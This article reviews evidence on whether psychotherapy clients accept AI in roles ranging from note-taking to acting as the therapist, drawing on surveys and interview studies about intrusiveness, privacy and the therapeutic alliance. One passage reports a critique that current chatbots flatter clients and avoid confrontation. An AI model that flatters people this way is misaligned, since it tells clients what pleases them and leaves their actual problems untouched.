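# Do clients accept AI in psychotherapy? Intrusiveness, relational care and consent

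## What roles can AI have in therapy, and what would make it intrusive?

Psychotherapy is the treatment of psychological distress through regular conversation with a trained therapist. Cognitive behavioural therapists work on particular thoughts and habits, often with written exercises between sessions, while psychodynamic therapists look for lasting patterns beneath the present trouble. In every school, individual therapy is meant to be a private conversation between two people. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in therapy in several ways, mostly in the form of large language models, programs that can summarise and write text. Some therapists use them for paperwork, and some use them to review what clients have said or written. Some services offer a chatbot in place of the therapist. These uses require very different things of a client, and a client who accepts one may well refuse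 another.

Therapists have taken up AI quickly. The American Psychological Association surveyed 1,742 licensed psychologists in 2025, and 44% had never used an AI tool at work, down from 71% in 2024, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *38% of psychologists fear job loss from AI*. Monthly use rose from 11% to 29%. Much of this use is routine. Vaile Wright, a senior director at the association, told Michigan Public (2025) that most psychologists use AI for emails, homework assignments, some report writing and help with documentation. All About Cookies' *Your Therapist May Be Using AI to Record Your Sessions* misreports the 29% as the share of therapists who record sessions with AI. The figure covers AI tools of every kind.

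Surveys elsewhere suggest the same caution. Vernmark and Andersson (2026), in *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students*, found that 30.5% used generative AI for work daily or weekly, most commonly to look up and check information. Much of therapists' AI use may not involve clients' words. The American Psychiatric Association (2026) reports that 20% of the psychiatrists in its survey used AI for clinical note-taking, but psychiatrists are medical doctors, and many of their appointments are about medication rather than therapy.

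### The alliance, and why openness matters

Many therapists regard their work as relational care, meaning care in which the relationship between client and therapist is part of the treatment. The standard account of that relationship comes from *The Generalizability of the Psychoanalytic Concept of the Working Alliance* (Bordin, 1979), which restated a psychoanalytic idea to fit any school of therapy. Bordin's working alliance, now usually called the therapeutic alliance, has three parts: agreement on goals, agreement on each person's tasks, and a bond between client and therapist. For someone with panic attacks, the goal might be to ride the underground again and the task to keep a diary of each attack. The bond lets that person write honestly in the diary. Bordin expected the bond to vary with the work, with attention to "the more protected recesses of inner experience" requiring a deeper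 kind of trust than a daily record form does.

*The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.278 between the alliance and the outcome of face-to-face treatment. This corresponds to a modest 8% or so of the variation in outcome, but the relation held across types of therapy, countries and ways of measuring. The correlation was almost the same, 0.275, in 23 studies of internet-based therapy, which is evidence against the idea that any technology between client and therapist must spoil the alliance. Clients who are already getting better may think more highly of their therapists, so these correlations don't establish that the alliance improves outcomes or show how much treatment would suffer if AI weakened it.

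It could suffer, for example, if clients withhold information. A therapist can work only with what comes up, and Bordin noted that even therapies with no interest in the continuous flow of inner experience "require honesty in reporting on one's life". Yet clients often hold back. *Self-disclosure by adolescents in therapy for eating difficulties* cites earlier research in which 39% of participants had kept information about their eating disorder from a therapist because of a problem in the relationship, such as distrust or fear of judgement. *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of TikTok posts, also links concealment to a weak alliance. Privacy seems to be part of the bond too. *Exploring How People With Intellectual Disabilities Experience the Therapeutic Alliance*, a review that sorted clients' accounts under Bordin's three headings, placed confidentiality under the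 bond, based on ten studies.

*Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,573 archived sessions and found that clients disclosed slightly more just after the therapist had responded with empathy or asked an exploratory question. Rapport in the previous session was not associated with disclosure. But the sessions came from only 37 clients, who had attended more than 40 each on average. People who stay that long presumably already trust their therapist well enough, so the data contain little about clients who don't.

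### Five roles for AI

Take an imagined client, Ruth, who sees a therapist every week for panic attacks and has not yet told anyone how much she drinks.

The therapist might first bring in an AI notetaker, also called an ambient scribe. It records or transcribes the session and drafts the clinical note, which the therapist corrects and files. Ruth never reads the software's output, but it processes everything she says. The notetaker saves the therapist time. In an October 2025 survey of 528 psychologists by the National Register of Health Service Psychologists, those who used AI to cut administrative work saved an average of almost four hours a week.

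In a second role, software analyses Ruth's sessions or homework and gives the therapist its findings. Chen and colleagues' study shows what is technically possible with sessions. A language model scored every speaking turn for qualities such as empathy, self-disclosure and nine emotions, and its agreement with human raters ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect. *Exploring Customizable Interactive Tools for Therapeutic Homework Support in Mental Health Counseling* (Wang, Escamilla and colleagues, 2026) describes TheraTrack, a homework prototype built for therapists. It would turn Ruth's panic diary, mood ratings and, if she opted in, sleep and heart-rate data from her devices into a summary for the therapist to read before she arrives. The therapist could also ask a chatbot about her records. Ruth might then hear, five minutes into the session, that her attacks tend to follow bad nights.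 She might find that attentive, but she might also wonder whether the therapist or the software had noticed the pattern.

The third role is the AI-assisted reply. Ruth writes to say that she can't face Thursday's session, AI drafts an answer, and the therapist edits and sends it. Ruth receives a message from her therapist that software partly wrote, and she can't reliably tell unless the therapist says so. A live version would show the therapist suggested responses during a video session. Whether AI use is disclosed or covert matters in every role, but covert use is especially easy in this one.

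AI can also support Ruth between sessions, when she opens a chatbot at two in the morning because her heart is racing. Her therapist may have recommended the program, or she may have found it herself. In a survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists, more than three-quarters said that patients discuss AI in therapy, according to the American Psychological Association's June 2026 release *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI as a second* reports from the same survey that about one in three had patients who used AI as a second therapist. In Sweden, 44.6% of Vernmark and Andersson's respondents had patients or clients who used generative AI for their mental health. These are shares of therapists, and a therapist with one such client counts as much as a therapist with twenty, so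 the share of clients could be far lower. Still, they show that some clients bring AI into their care without a therapist proposing it.

In the last role, AI is Ruth's only therapist. Researchers disagree about whether an alliance can exist here. Bordin wrote of a person who seeks change and a "change agent", and *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?* suggests that this wording might let the concept cover apps. The same paper cites a study in which users of a self-guided app completed a standard alliance questionnaire, and their scores rose during the programme to levels comparable with human therapy. Cadena, Walther and Brünahl (2026), in *From Alliance to Nexus*, think such scores are misleading. When a human therapist challenges a client, the alliance may weaken for a while (therapists call this a rupture), and repairing it can make it stronger.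 Cadena and colleagues argue that current chatbots flatter clients and avoid confrontation, so apparent agreement on goals is closer to mirroring. If Ruth says she drinks only to get to sleep, a chatbot that sympathises may earn a high rating for warmth without changing her drinking. Their objection is to how present systems behave, and they acknowledge that some developers are trying to correct this.

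### Three things a client may find intrusive

Perceived intrusiveness is a client's sense that AI has entered a private conversation or relationship where it is unwelcome. The term covers at least three complaints that need different remedies.

Ruth may object to being recorded. She would dislike having a device capture her voice and her crying even if the file never left the room and the therapist deleted it that evening. A tape recorder might bother her just as much. If that is her objection, the therapist could dictate a summary to the software after she leaves.

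A client who tolerates the microphone may still worry about where the data go. According to All About Cookies, the audio usually goes to a company's servers, where software transcribes it and produces the note. HIPAA, the US law on the privacy of health information, sets standards for protecting the data, but complying with it does not rule out a breach or a subpoena. Clients can also lose control of their information without being recorded. In the National Register's survey, 13.3% of the psychologists who used AI had entered protected health information into AI tools. Some may have used products whose makers had agreed to protect such information, so these were not necessarily violations, but a client would have trouble telling which kind of tool her therapist had used.

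The third complaint is that AI comes between client and therapist. Even if nobody records Ruth and her data stay on the clinic's own computer, she may still mind that her therapist read a summary of her diary instead of the diary, or that a program wrote a kind sentence in Tuesday's message. Better encryption would not help, because her complaint is about her therapist's attention and who wrote the message. When AI is the therapist, the complaint is instead that there is no human relationship.

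In practice, these complaints occur together. All About Cookies retells an NPR story from May 2026 about Molly Quinn, a librarian in Arkansas, who realised halfway through a session that her therapist of two years had stopped taking notes and had an iPad there instead. Quinn felt that the therapist had compromised her privacy, and she never went back. But she also could no longer see her therapist writing, and she had discovered the iPad for herself. One case can't show which of the three made her leave.

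### What therapists suspect about clients

The suspicion that clients might find AI both intrusive and at odds with relational care appears in Wang and colleagues' study of TheraTrack, a dashboard with AI summaries. They designed it using a survey of 27 licensed therapists and weekly meetings with three, then tested it with 14 other therapists between March and May 2025. Each of the 14 explored the dashboard for 15 to 20 minutes using a simulated client's records and was then interviewed. Eleven strongly agreed that the AI summaries reduced their workload, and half clearly wanted to use the system in the long term. Three were more reserved, and the researchers mention uncertainty about how clients would receive the tool as one possible reason. One participant wondered how a client would perceive such a display and whether it could do harm. Another would happily show clients a chart of their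 sleep and mood but would not want them to read the AI summaries.

In their discussion, Wang and colleagues write that therapists recognised that clients might view algorithmic involvement as intrusive or inconsistent with the relational care they expect. They do not say how many of the 14 thought so, and they quote nobody saying it. They also use "intrusive" for software that would pass definitive judgements or propose next steps unasked. Such software would intrude on the therapist's judgement, but a client might not mind it.

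Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask any clients. They report a hypothesis from therapists after about an hour with the tool and a simulated client who could not object. The hypothesis deserves testing because therapists regularly see how clients react, but they may also be attributing their own unease to their clients.

The most direct way to measure intrusiveness is to ask clients how intrusive they find a particular use of AI. Much of the evidence on clients is indirect and comes from comfort ratings, privacy questions, and reports of self-censoring, which means leaving out or softening what one would otherwise have said. None of these measures intrusiveness exactly. Ruth's answer to a privacy question would reveal her worry about the company's servers, but not her feelings about the borrowed sentence. A client might report low comfort only because they doubt the notes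 will be accurate. Self-censoring is closest to the harm that therapists fear, but clients kept secrets from therapists before AI, so a study needs a comparison group without AI to show that the tool made any difference.

### Acceptability, consent and continued engagement

Acceptability is how appropriate or agreeable a person judges a use of AI to be. Researchers usually measure it with a rating scale, often in a vignette study, where people read about an imagined situation and say how they would respond. Consent is a client's agreement to a particular tool at a particular time, which she may later withdraw. Continued engagement is whether she keeps coming to therapy afterwards and still speaks openly there. Willingness to engage is the broader readiness to start therapy, agree to a tool, talk freely and stay.

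Ruth could score differently on each. She might rate the notetaker two out of five but sign the form anyway, because it came in a stack of intake papers and she did not want to seem difficult in her first session. She might attend every week for a year and never mention the drinking. A clinic that counted only signatures and attendance would record no problem. Another client might say in a survey that AI has no place in therapy, then agree to the software after a trusted therapist explains what it does, and forget about it by the third session.

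## How many clients accept AI, and in which roles?

The share of people who say they accept AI in therapy depends on the role the survey describes. About a quarter of American adults say they would be comfortable with an AI therapist in place of an in-person visit. In two surveys of medical patients, about half viewed AI notetakers favourably. Pollsters have mostly asked about AI as the therapist, and have mostly surveyed the general public. Figures from people in therapy about the tools their own therapists might use are scarcer.

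### Two reviews with different answers

The review closest to the question is *Adult Clients’ Attitudes Towards Using Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*, which covers ten studies published between 2019 and 2025. Its main finding is that clients prefer human therapists. How acceptable they found AI depended on trust, empathy, cost and whether they expected it to work. Attitudes also varied with clients' psychological difficulties and with self-stigma, meaning shame about having such difficulties. But a client who much prefers her therapist to any chatbot might still be glad of the chatbot at two in the morning, and her preference wouldn't show what she thinks of an AI notetaker.

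Fan, Xie and Xia (2026) seem to have reached a different answer in *A Meta-Analysis of the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Psychotherapy*. They pooled ten studies, with 1,967 participants, that measured acceptance of both a conversational AI and a conventional treatment. Because the studies used different rating scales, they converted each difference into standard deviations. On average, people accepted AI 0.17 standard deviations less than the conventional treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 against AI to 0.57 in its favour, so the true average could be anywhere from a strong preference for conventional treatment to a moderate preference for AI.

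Results also varied widely around the average. Fan and colleagues put the heterogeneity at 98%, meaning that almost all the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. The samples ranged from 8 to 428 people. Some studies measured willingness to use AI, while others measured trust or satisfaction. Satisfaction ratings normally come from people who have tried the program, and they are unlikely to include its firmest opponents. Larger and more recent studies found lower acceptance. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if small studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, a possibility Fan and colleagues could not rule out. They rate the certainty of their evidence as very low.

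The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. A result this imprecise does not rule out a clear preference for human therapists. A person can also rate two treatments equally acceptable on a five-point scale and still always choose the same one.

### AI as the therapist

Békés and Aafjes-van Doorn (2026), in *Who Wants to Have an AI Therapist?*, asked patients, clinicians and the public the same questions. They recruited all three groups between July 2024 and January 2025 through Prolific, an online platform that pays research participants. Almost all of the 451 patients lived in the United States; 398 were in therapy at the time and the rest were waiting for it. The 658 clinicians came mainly from the United States and Britain. The sample of 520 members of the public matched the US census on age, sex and ethnicity.

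Everyone scored the same set of statements from 1 to 5 for three services: video sessions with a human therapist, a chatbot that exchanges text messages, and an avatar that the person can see and hear. The public accepted the two AI services more than the patients did. Clinicians were consistently sceptical, especially about how usable the services would be.

The instructions described AI favourably. Respondents read that AI therapists are available around the clock, and that most people who use the chatbot report "it's as if they are texting with a human therapist". A neutral description might well have produced lower scores. The scale also combines statements about convenience with statements about human connection, privacy and the expected quality of therapy, so a chatbot rated well for convenience and badly for connection could still score near the middle.

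Percentages have to come from opinion polls, and the most useful poll question is one that the polling company YouGov has repeated over six years. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 1,082 US adult citizens imagined that they were seeking therapy and rated how comfortable they would be "using a smartphone app and working with an AI therapist". The question mentioned an in-person visit as the alternative. In April 2026, 8% said very comfortable, 16% somewhat comfortable, 17% somewhat uncomfortable and 49% very uncomfortable, while 11% didn't know. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* puts the total who were comfortable at 23%, not 24%, because of rounding.

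When YouGov (2020) asked 3,828 adults nearly the same question, 25% were comfortable. In August 2025 the figure was 21%, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). These results show no clear change, given margins of error of about four points in the two later polls, even though chatbots improved a great deal in the meantime. But the share who were very uncomfortable rose from 37% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, and fewer people answered that they didn't know. People who had no opinion when AI therapists were a remote idea may have since formed a negative one, though YouGov did not follow the same people from poll to poll.

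Wording makes a difference even within one company's polls. YouGov's *Can an AI chatbot be your therapist?* reports that in May 2024, 34% of 1,500 US adults said they would be comfortable sharing mental health concerns with an AI chatbot instead of a human therapist. That is well above the figures for the "AI therapist", although the alternative was a human in each case. Sharing concerns with a chatbot sounds like less of a commitment than entering treatment with one, and YouGov's summary describes the chatbot as confidential, while the question about the AI therapist did not mention confidentiality.

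### The poll behind the 11% and the 8%

A lower but more widely reported figure comes from an online poll of 1,502 US adults that YouGov ran in August 2025. Only about 11% said they would be open to using AI for mental health care, and 8% said they trust it. NPR reported both numbers in its May 2026 story *Therapists are using AI to take notes*.

YouGov's own article paraphrases the questions without giving their exact wording. It reports that 11% of respondents were open to using AI-powered tools for mental health, while 49% were reluctant. It also reports that 8% trusted AI tools to give accurate and helpful recommendations for mental health or wellness, while 53% did not. Only 4% had ever used such a tool.

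Neither question mentioned therapists' use of AI, so the poll has little bearing on how comfortable patients are with AI in therapy, although NPR cited the figures as evidence of this in a story about notetakers. Someone who distrusts a program's advice about depression could still be content for her therapist to use software that writes up the session, because that software doesn't advise her.

Even as a measure of openness to AI tools, 11% probably makes people seem more hostile than they are. In YouGov's other poll that month, 21% of Americans said they would be comfortable with an AI therapist, which seems a bigger step than being open to AI tools. The answer options may explain the gap. In the poll that found 11%, the open and the reluctant add up to 60%, and the other 40% were presumably neutral or unsure. The question about the AI therapist had no neutral option, so people in the middle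 had to lean one way or say they didn't know.

### Using AI without calling it therapy

Many people who reject an AI therapist already tell a chatbot about their troubles. In YouGov's poll of April 2026, 25% had asked AI for advice on a personal matter and 14% had talked to it for companionship, but only 6% had used it for therapy. A further 17% would consider using it for therapy, while 72% would not, compared with 50% who ruled out asking it for personal advice. Some conversations that people call advice may be much like those that others call therapy.

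Estimates of how many people use AI for their mental health vary so widely that no single one deserves much confidence. A few weeks after YouGov found 4%, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,519 US adults whether they had used an AI tool for mental health or emotional support, and 22% said they had (*Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support*). The questions were worded too similarly to explain much of the difference. But the two companies recruit respondents differently, and YouGov's other questions were about AI-powered health and wellness tools, which may have led people to think of specialised apps rather than ChatGPT. Open Minds' *More Than Half Of Survey Respondents Use AI To Help Manage Stress* reports a December 2025 survey of 507 adults for George Mason University, in which 53.6% used chatbots to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs,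 a category broad enough to include asking for tips on sleeping before an exam.

Verasight also asked people what they would do if they felt significantly distressed that night. Verasight's *Turning to AI when distressed remains unlikely* reports that 18% were likely to consult an AI assistant before reaching out to a human, while 75% were unlikely to. The question is only about consulting AI first, so someone who would call her sister and then use a chatbot would have to answer "unlikely".

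People who use AI don't necessarily approve of it, either. Adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to turn to chatbots for emotional support, but 49% of them think chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, according to Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026). A clinic could be badly wrong to assume that its young clients would welcome an AI service because they use chatbots.

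### AI working with a human therapist

People tend to be more favourable when a human therapist stays involved, though few surveys test this directly. In May 2024, YouGov asked the 35% of Americans who had heard of mental health chatbots how they would like to see them offered. Of these, 48% preferred chatbots that were part of existing services, 20% preferred standalone ones and 16% would be happy with either. "Part of existing services" could mean that a therapist reads every conversation, or only that a clinic's website links to the chatbot.

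*Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy* (Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of 205 adults in Germany, 77 of whom had been in therapy at some point. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about particular uses, again from 1 to 5. App-based support averaged 3.3, diagnostic interviews 3.23, chatbots 2.72 and robots with human facial features 2.29. The same people rated every use, so differences between samples can't explain the ranking.

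However, the statements differ in more than the technology. The one about diagnosis described an interview with AI "if the therapy is subsequently conducted with psychologists", so it included a human therapist. The one about apps doesn't mention AI in its published English version, and it may have been the most popular "use of AI" in the study because people were thinking of a mood diary. Neither the chatbot statement nor the robot statement specified who would supervise. The ranking could therefore mean that people want a human in charge, or just that they prefer familiar technology.

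Lukas (2024), in *A Study about Distribution and Acceptance of Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, compared the two arrangements more directly, with online surveys of 444 members of the German public and 351 mental health specialists. Some of the public already used chatbots to cope with distress. According to the English abstract, people are "more open" to using the technology together with specialists, but the German abstract describes them only as open to the combination. The German version is safer to rely on, and it still shows that people who confide in a chatbot don't necessarily want to exclude professionals.

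In a Chinese study, *When and How to Integrate Multimodal Large Language Models in College Psychotherapy*, Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2025) held group discussions with 15 college therapists, interviewed 20 students and then surveyed students more widely. They asked about models that can process images and sound as well as text. Students and therapists wanted AI to help assess students and match them with a suitable therapist before therapy, and to recognise emotions in real time during sessions. They had serious doubts about the competence and privacy of AI that would conduct the whole therapy. Wang, Sheng and colleagues conclude that for now AI's best role is as an aid to the therapist.

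The interest in emotion recognition is surprising, because a program has to watch or listen throughout the session to read a student's face or voice. That seems far more intrusive than a chatbot the student can close. These students may have been unusually relaxed about it. All 20 interviewees had used such models before, and most were invited to the study by their own therapists, which would tend to leave out anyone on bad terms with a therapist or uneasy with the technology.

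### Recording and analysing sessions

In two online surveys between December 2022 and March 2023, Aafjes-van Doorn asked 954 patients and 248 clinicians about recording therapy sessions for AI to analyze. Therapy tends to go better when therapists track clients' symptoms and the alliance from one session to the next, but the questionnaires are tedious and people often leave them unfinished. A program might estimate the same scores from a video of the session, provided that therapist and client both agreed to be recorded. Both groups were interested, but patients were significantly more willing than clinicians to record their sessions and took a more positive view of the feedback that AI could provide.

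These answers are now dated. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in November 2022, so most respondents had little experience of a program that could summarise an hour's conversation, and they had not yet read several years of news about AI companies and personal data. They were also considering video for tracking their own progress. A client might agree to that but refuse an audio recording that mainly saves the therapist paperwork.

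The comparison is relevant to the worry therapists expressed about TheraTrack, that clients might find AI intrusive, because here the clinicians were more reluctant than the patients. The clinicians had their own reasons, since a recording captures the therapist's mistakes as well as the client's secrets. But many patients could still refuse even if patients are more willing than clinicians, so the difference between the groups doesn't show how many clients would agree.

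More recent figures come from general medicine. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* (Leiserowitz, Mansfield and colleagues) reports a survey emailed to 9,171 primary care patients in early 2024, before the University of California, Davis introduced an AI notetaker in its clinics. The email described a tool resembling a mobile phone that "listens to the conversation and automatically creates notes", which the physician would then review. When asked how the tool would affect their visits, 48% of respondents were positive, 33% neutral and 19% negative. Only 1,893 patients, about one in five of those invited, completed the survey, and 87% of them were over 50.

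Many patients had sat through appointments while the doctor typed, and they called current note-taking impersonal or distracting in 23% of their comments on it. In 42% of comments on the new tool's benefits, patients hoped for better human contact. The most common concern was accuracy (39% of comments), followed by privacy (15%) and dislike of being recorded (13%).

This is a reason to be careful about applying the 48% to therapy. A medical notetaker can remove something patients already resent. Ruth's therapist may only jot down a few words during the session and write the note after she has left. If so, the software would listen to her session without giving her any more of the therapist's attention.

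Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller (2026) surveyed patients in the waiting room of an English fracture clinic for *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*. Of the 54 who answered the relevant questions, 29 (54%) were comfortable with AI listening to the consultation and 11 were not. If given the choice, 26 would be likely to opt in and 13 would be unlikely to. With so few people, each percentage could be off by about 13 points either way.

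Kathiramalai and colleagues also asked whether patients would be less open about their concerns with AI in the room. Sixteen said they would, while 24 disagreed. Only 11 had said they were uncomfortable with the software, so at least five of the 16 expected to be less open even though they hadn't reported discomfort. The question would matter more in therapy, because clients can leave out the problem they came about, whereas someone with a broken wrist usually has little to hide from the surgeon.

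The table lists the main results. The percentages and averages come from different kinds of question, so the rows show the range of answers but can't be ranked exactly.

| Role | Who answered | What they considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI as the only therapist | 1,082 US citizens, April 2026 (YouGov) | Comfort with an AI therapist instead of an in-person visit | 23% comfortable, 66% uncomfortable |
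| AI as the only therapist | US patients and public, and clinicians in several countries, 2024–25 (Békés and Aafjes-van Doorn) | Acceptance of a chatbot and an avatar | Public most accepting, clinicians consistently sceptical |
| First source of support | 1,519 US adults, September 2025 (Verasight) | Consulting AI before a human when distressed | 18% likely, 75% unlikely |
| Chatbot within a service | US adults who knew of such chatbots, May 2024 (YouGov) | Part of existing services or standalone | 48% part of services, 20% standalone |
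| Diagnosis before human therapy | 205 German adults, 2023 (Nagel and colleagues) | Agreement from 1 to 5 | 3.23, against 2.72 for chatbots |
| Recording and analysing therapy | 954 patients, 248 clinicians, 2022–23 (Aafjes-van Doorn) | Willingness to record sessions on video | Patients more willing than clinicians |
| Notetaker in general medicine | 1,893 US patients, 2024 (Leiserowitz and colleagues) | Expected effect on the visit | 48% positive, 19% negative |
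| Notetaker in general medicine | 54 UK patients, 2026 (Kathiramalai and colleagues) | Likelihood of opting in | 48% likely, 24% unlikely |

None of these questions covers AI-assisted replies.

### Why the results differ

Much of the spread is probably due to the role each question describes. The best evidence comes from studies in which the same people judged several uses, because the YouGov and UC Davis figures come from different groups, Americans of all ages and mostly older patients who already had a doctor. In the German survey, the average was about one point lower for humanlike robots than for apps. Nagel and colleagues found that the type of use mattered substantially more than respondents' personal characteristics. But Békés and Aafjes-van Doorn found that general attitudes to AI were closely tied to acceptance of AI therapy, so answers about any role will also reflect what people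 think of AI as a whole.

The effect of human supervision on acceptance is harder to separate from the effect of the AI's role. A doctor reviews what an AI notetaker writes, while the AI therapist YouGov describes works without a human. In the surveys above, the tool and the supervision varied together. To measure the effect of supervision alone, a researcher would have to describe the same chatbot to everyone and tell only half of them that a therapist reads the conversations. The survey results point the same way in three countries, so human involvement probably raises acceptance. But they can't show by how much, or what kind of involvement people have in mind, which might be more than a therapist glancing at a summary once a month.

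The evidence is mixed on whether people in therapy are less accepting of AI therapists than the public. Békés and Aafjes-van Doorn found that they were, perhaps because people in therapy picture losing a therapist they know, while others picture an app they might try one day. Nagel and colleagues found no significant difference between people with and without experience of therapy, but only 77 participants had that experience, so the study could have missed a small difference. If Békés and Aafjes-van Doorn's American result holds generally, polls of the public overstate how many clients would accept AI as their therapist. It wouldn't show whether polls also overstate acceptance of an AI notetaker, since a client who trusts her therapist may extend some of that trust to the therapist's software.

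The remaining difference is what people would get if they refused AI. YouGov's respondents could compare the AI therapist with an in-person visit, as though one were available. Many people who need therapy face months on a waiting list or can't afford it, and for them the alternative to AI may be a self-help book or nothing. In the studies that Fan and colleagues pooled, people accepted AI more readily than bibliotherapy (treatment through reading). The prospect of being seen sooner may also make AI more acceptable. Pennic (2025) reports in *Survey* that half of respondents to an Iris Telehealth survey were open to AI-enabled triage for faster mental health treatment. The company has an interest in that result, and triage is a much smaller role than therapy, but the offer of faster treatment is closer to the choice that people on a waiting list face.

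## Why do many clients think AI is out of place in therapy?

Most people who object to AI in therapy say that therapy needs another human being. They doubt that a program can understand or care about them, and some also worry about who else will have access to what they say. In experiments, people do find AI's messages less empathic when they know AI wrote them than when they believe a person did. But the drop is modest, and when people compare AI's supportive messages with human ones, they often rate AI's higher.

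Four studies asked people for their reasons in their own words, and only one of them set out to recruit people who had been in therapy. That study, *I Don't Trust AI* (Bates, Antor and colleagues, 2026), collected answers from 14 students aged 18 to 23 at a university in the American Midwest. Eight were in counselling at the time and the other six had been recently. The students spent 15 to 20 minutes typing their answers into an online form, so the researchers could not ask anyone to explain a remark.

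For *Students' Perspectives on Digital Psychotherapy*, Robitzsch, Lalgi and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten psychology students and ten medical students in Germany. The interviews took place in spring 2024 and lasted about half an hour each. Nine of the 20 had been psychotherapy patients, but the researchers chose the students mainly as future therapists, who have professional reasons to value human therapy.

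The other two studies used older data. *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health* (2025) reports video interviews held between December 2022 and February 2023 with 29 adults with anxiety, all patients of one Massachusetts health system. The researchers had identified 784 potentially eligible people, so those who took part were probably unusually interested in the subject. For *Applicable Scenarios, Desired Features, and Risks of AI Psychotherapists in Depression Treatment*, Xian, Yan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 452 people between March and May 2023 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Respondents read a scenario in which AI helped to treat depression, then answered three open questions. Their scores on a depression questionnaire ranged from 0 to the maximum of 27, so some had severe symptoms and others had none.

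### "It's not a real person"

When Robitzsch and colleagues asked about AI as the therapist, 16 of the 20 students stressed the value of human interaction. In the Massachusetts study, 21 of the 29 patients had positive if hesitant opinions of mental health chatbots, and 17 voiced doubts, often about empathy; many did both. The interviewers had time to ask only 17 people how acceptable such chatbots would be. Eleven of them rejected AI with no human involved, though many would welcome it alongside a therapist.

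The American students were often blunter. One, whom Bates and colleagues call Jake, wrote, "It's not a real person, so you're not gonna see real empathy." Another called the use of AI in counselling "incredibly impersonal".

Clients who make remarks like these may mean that AI will misunderstand people, or that nobody is there to care about them, however well the AI understands. The complaint about misunderstanding is now dated. The Massachusetts patients spoke within three months of ChatGPT's release, and many were judging AI by the chatbots that shops and banks used. One said she felt she had to get through "400 chatbots" before she got an answer. Even in the 2026 study, a student objected that AI can't do a basic maths problem, which is truer of older chatbots than of current ones.

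A more capable program would not satisfy Jake, though. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal* (2026) reports the same objection among people who had tried a chatbot for stress. Several disliked it for being a machine rather than for anything it wrote. One was uncomfortable with "the fact that it was not a real person", and another found its imitation of empathy annoying. Others thought it was kind, though they knew it was automated.

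It is hard to say how common the objection is. Only 47 of Xian and colleagues' 452 respondents (10%) mentioned a lack of human interaction, and 32 mentioned a lack of emotional engagement. Far more mentioned wrong diagnoses (165) and treatment errors (99). These results are hard to compare with the 16 students out of 20 because the questions differed. Xian and colleagues asked about the "potential risks" of AI, which naturally makes people think of mistakes. When the same respondents described what they wanted from a physician, 103 mentioned warmth and 93 empathy, about as many as mentioned professionalism. People also leave things out of short written answers that they would readily agree with if asked.

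### What goes unsaid

Suppose Ruth's therapist asks how her evenings are, and Ruth looks at the floor for a few seconds before saying "fine". A therapist in the room may guess that she has more to say, but a text chatbot would receive only the word "fine".

Some of Xian and colleagues' respondents worried that AI would misdiagnose people because it misses nonverbal cues, such as silences and gestures. But the study grouped this worry with every other cause of a wrong diagnosis under "diagnostic inaccuracy", so we can't tell from the category's 165 mentions how many people shared it.

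The more specific German interviews suggest that the complaint is partly about screens. Seventeen of the 20 students said digital therapy would give therapists less insight into body language, facial expressions and gestures. They meant therapy with human therapists, which most of them imagined taking place by video. One said the screen sometimes felt more like a wall. All 20 wanted at least some meetings in person.

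This objection is therefore much stronger against a chatbot than against an AI notetaker, which leaves the therapist in the room with Ruth. It would apply to the notetaker only if the therapist came to rely on its notes, which might include "fine" but not the pause. AI could also detect the pause if there were a camera, but a client who dislikes being recorded would probably find a camera worse.

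People want human judgement most strongly when someone's safety is at stake. Bates and colleagues report near-universal agreement that trained humans should handle a crisis. One student, Emma, wrote that AI is "good at following protocol, not adapting to the situation". In Massachusetts, even patients who were happy to use a chatbot on their own mostly expected a human to step in if someone mentioned suicide or self-harm.

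### Does AI suggest that the therapist is less engaged?

None of the four studies reports people objecting to AI because they saw it as a sign that their therapist had stopped making an effort, though this seems plausible. Some of Bates and colleagues' participants instead hoped that AI would take over scheduling and invoices and leave counsellors more time for clients. Drew approved of "basically anything that would ease their burden", provided that no patient information went into the software beyond appointment reminders. Riley came closer to the worry about effort, hoping that AI would make the business run more efficiently but fearing that it would replace human connection "with something artificial", though this fear was about where the profession is heading and not about Riley's own counsellor.

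The nearest evidence comes from general medicine. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (2024) describes an experiment in which about 1,050 people rated medical advice. One group believed that a human had written it, another that AI had, and a third that a human had worked with AI. People who believed AI had written the advice rated it 0.27 standard deviations less empathic than those who believed a human had. The drop was almost the same, 0.26, among those who believed a human had worked with AI. Both groups also rated the advice less reliable, but no harder to understand.

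So readers did not see more empathy when a doctor was involved. They may have assumed that the doctor had left the work to the software, or they may have disliked anything connected with AI, without forming an opinion of the doctor's effort. They were also judging a doctor they had never met, whereas a client has usually seen her therapist pay attention many times before AI comes up.

### Who else receives the client's words

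Among Xian and colleagues' respondents, 91 mentioned a privacy breach, twice as many as mentioned a lack of human interaction. In Massachusetts, a 27-year-old patient said that people who confide in a chatbot would want to know "where does this go, who is monitoring this?" Among the American students, Ava feared that what she told her counsellor in confidence "won't stay within the room", and Emily did not want her emotions "documented into a database".

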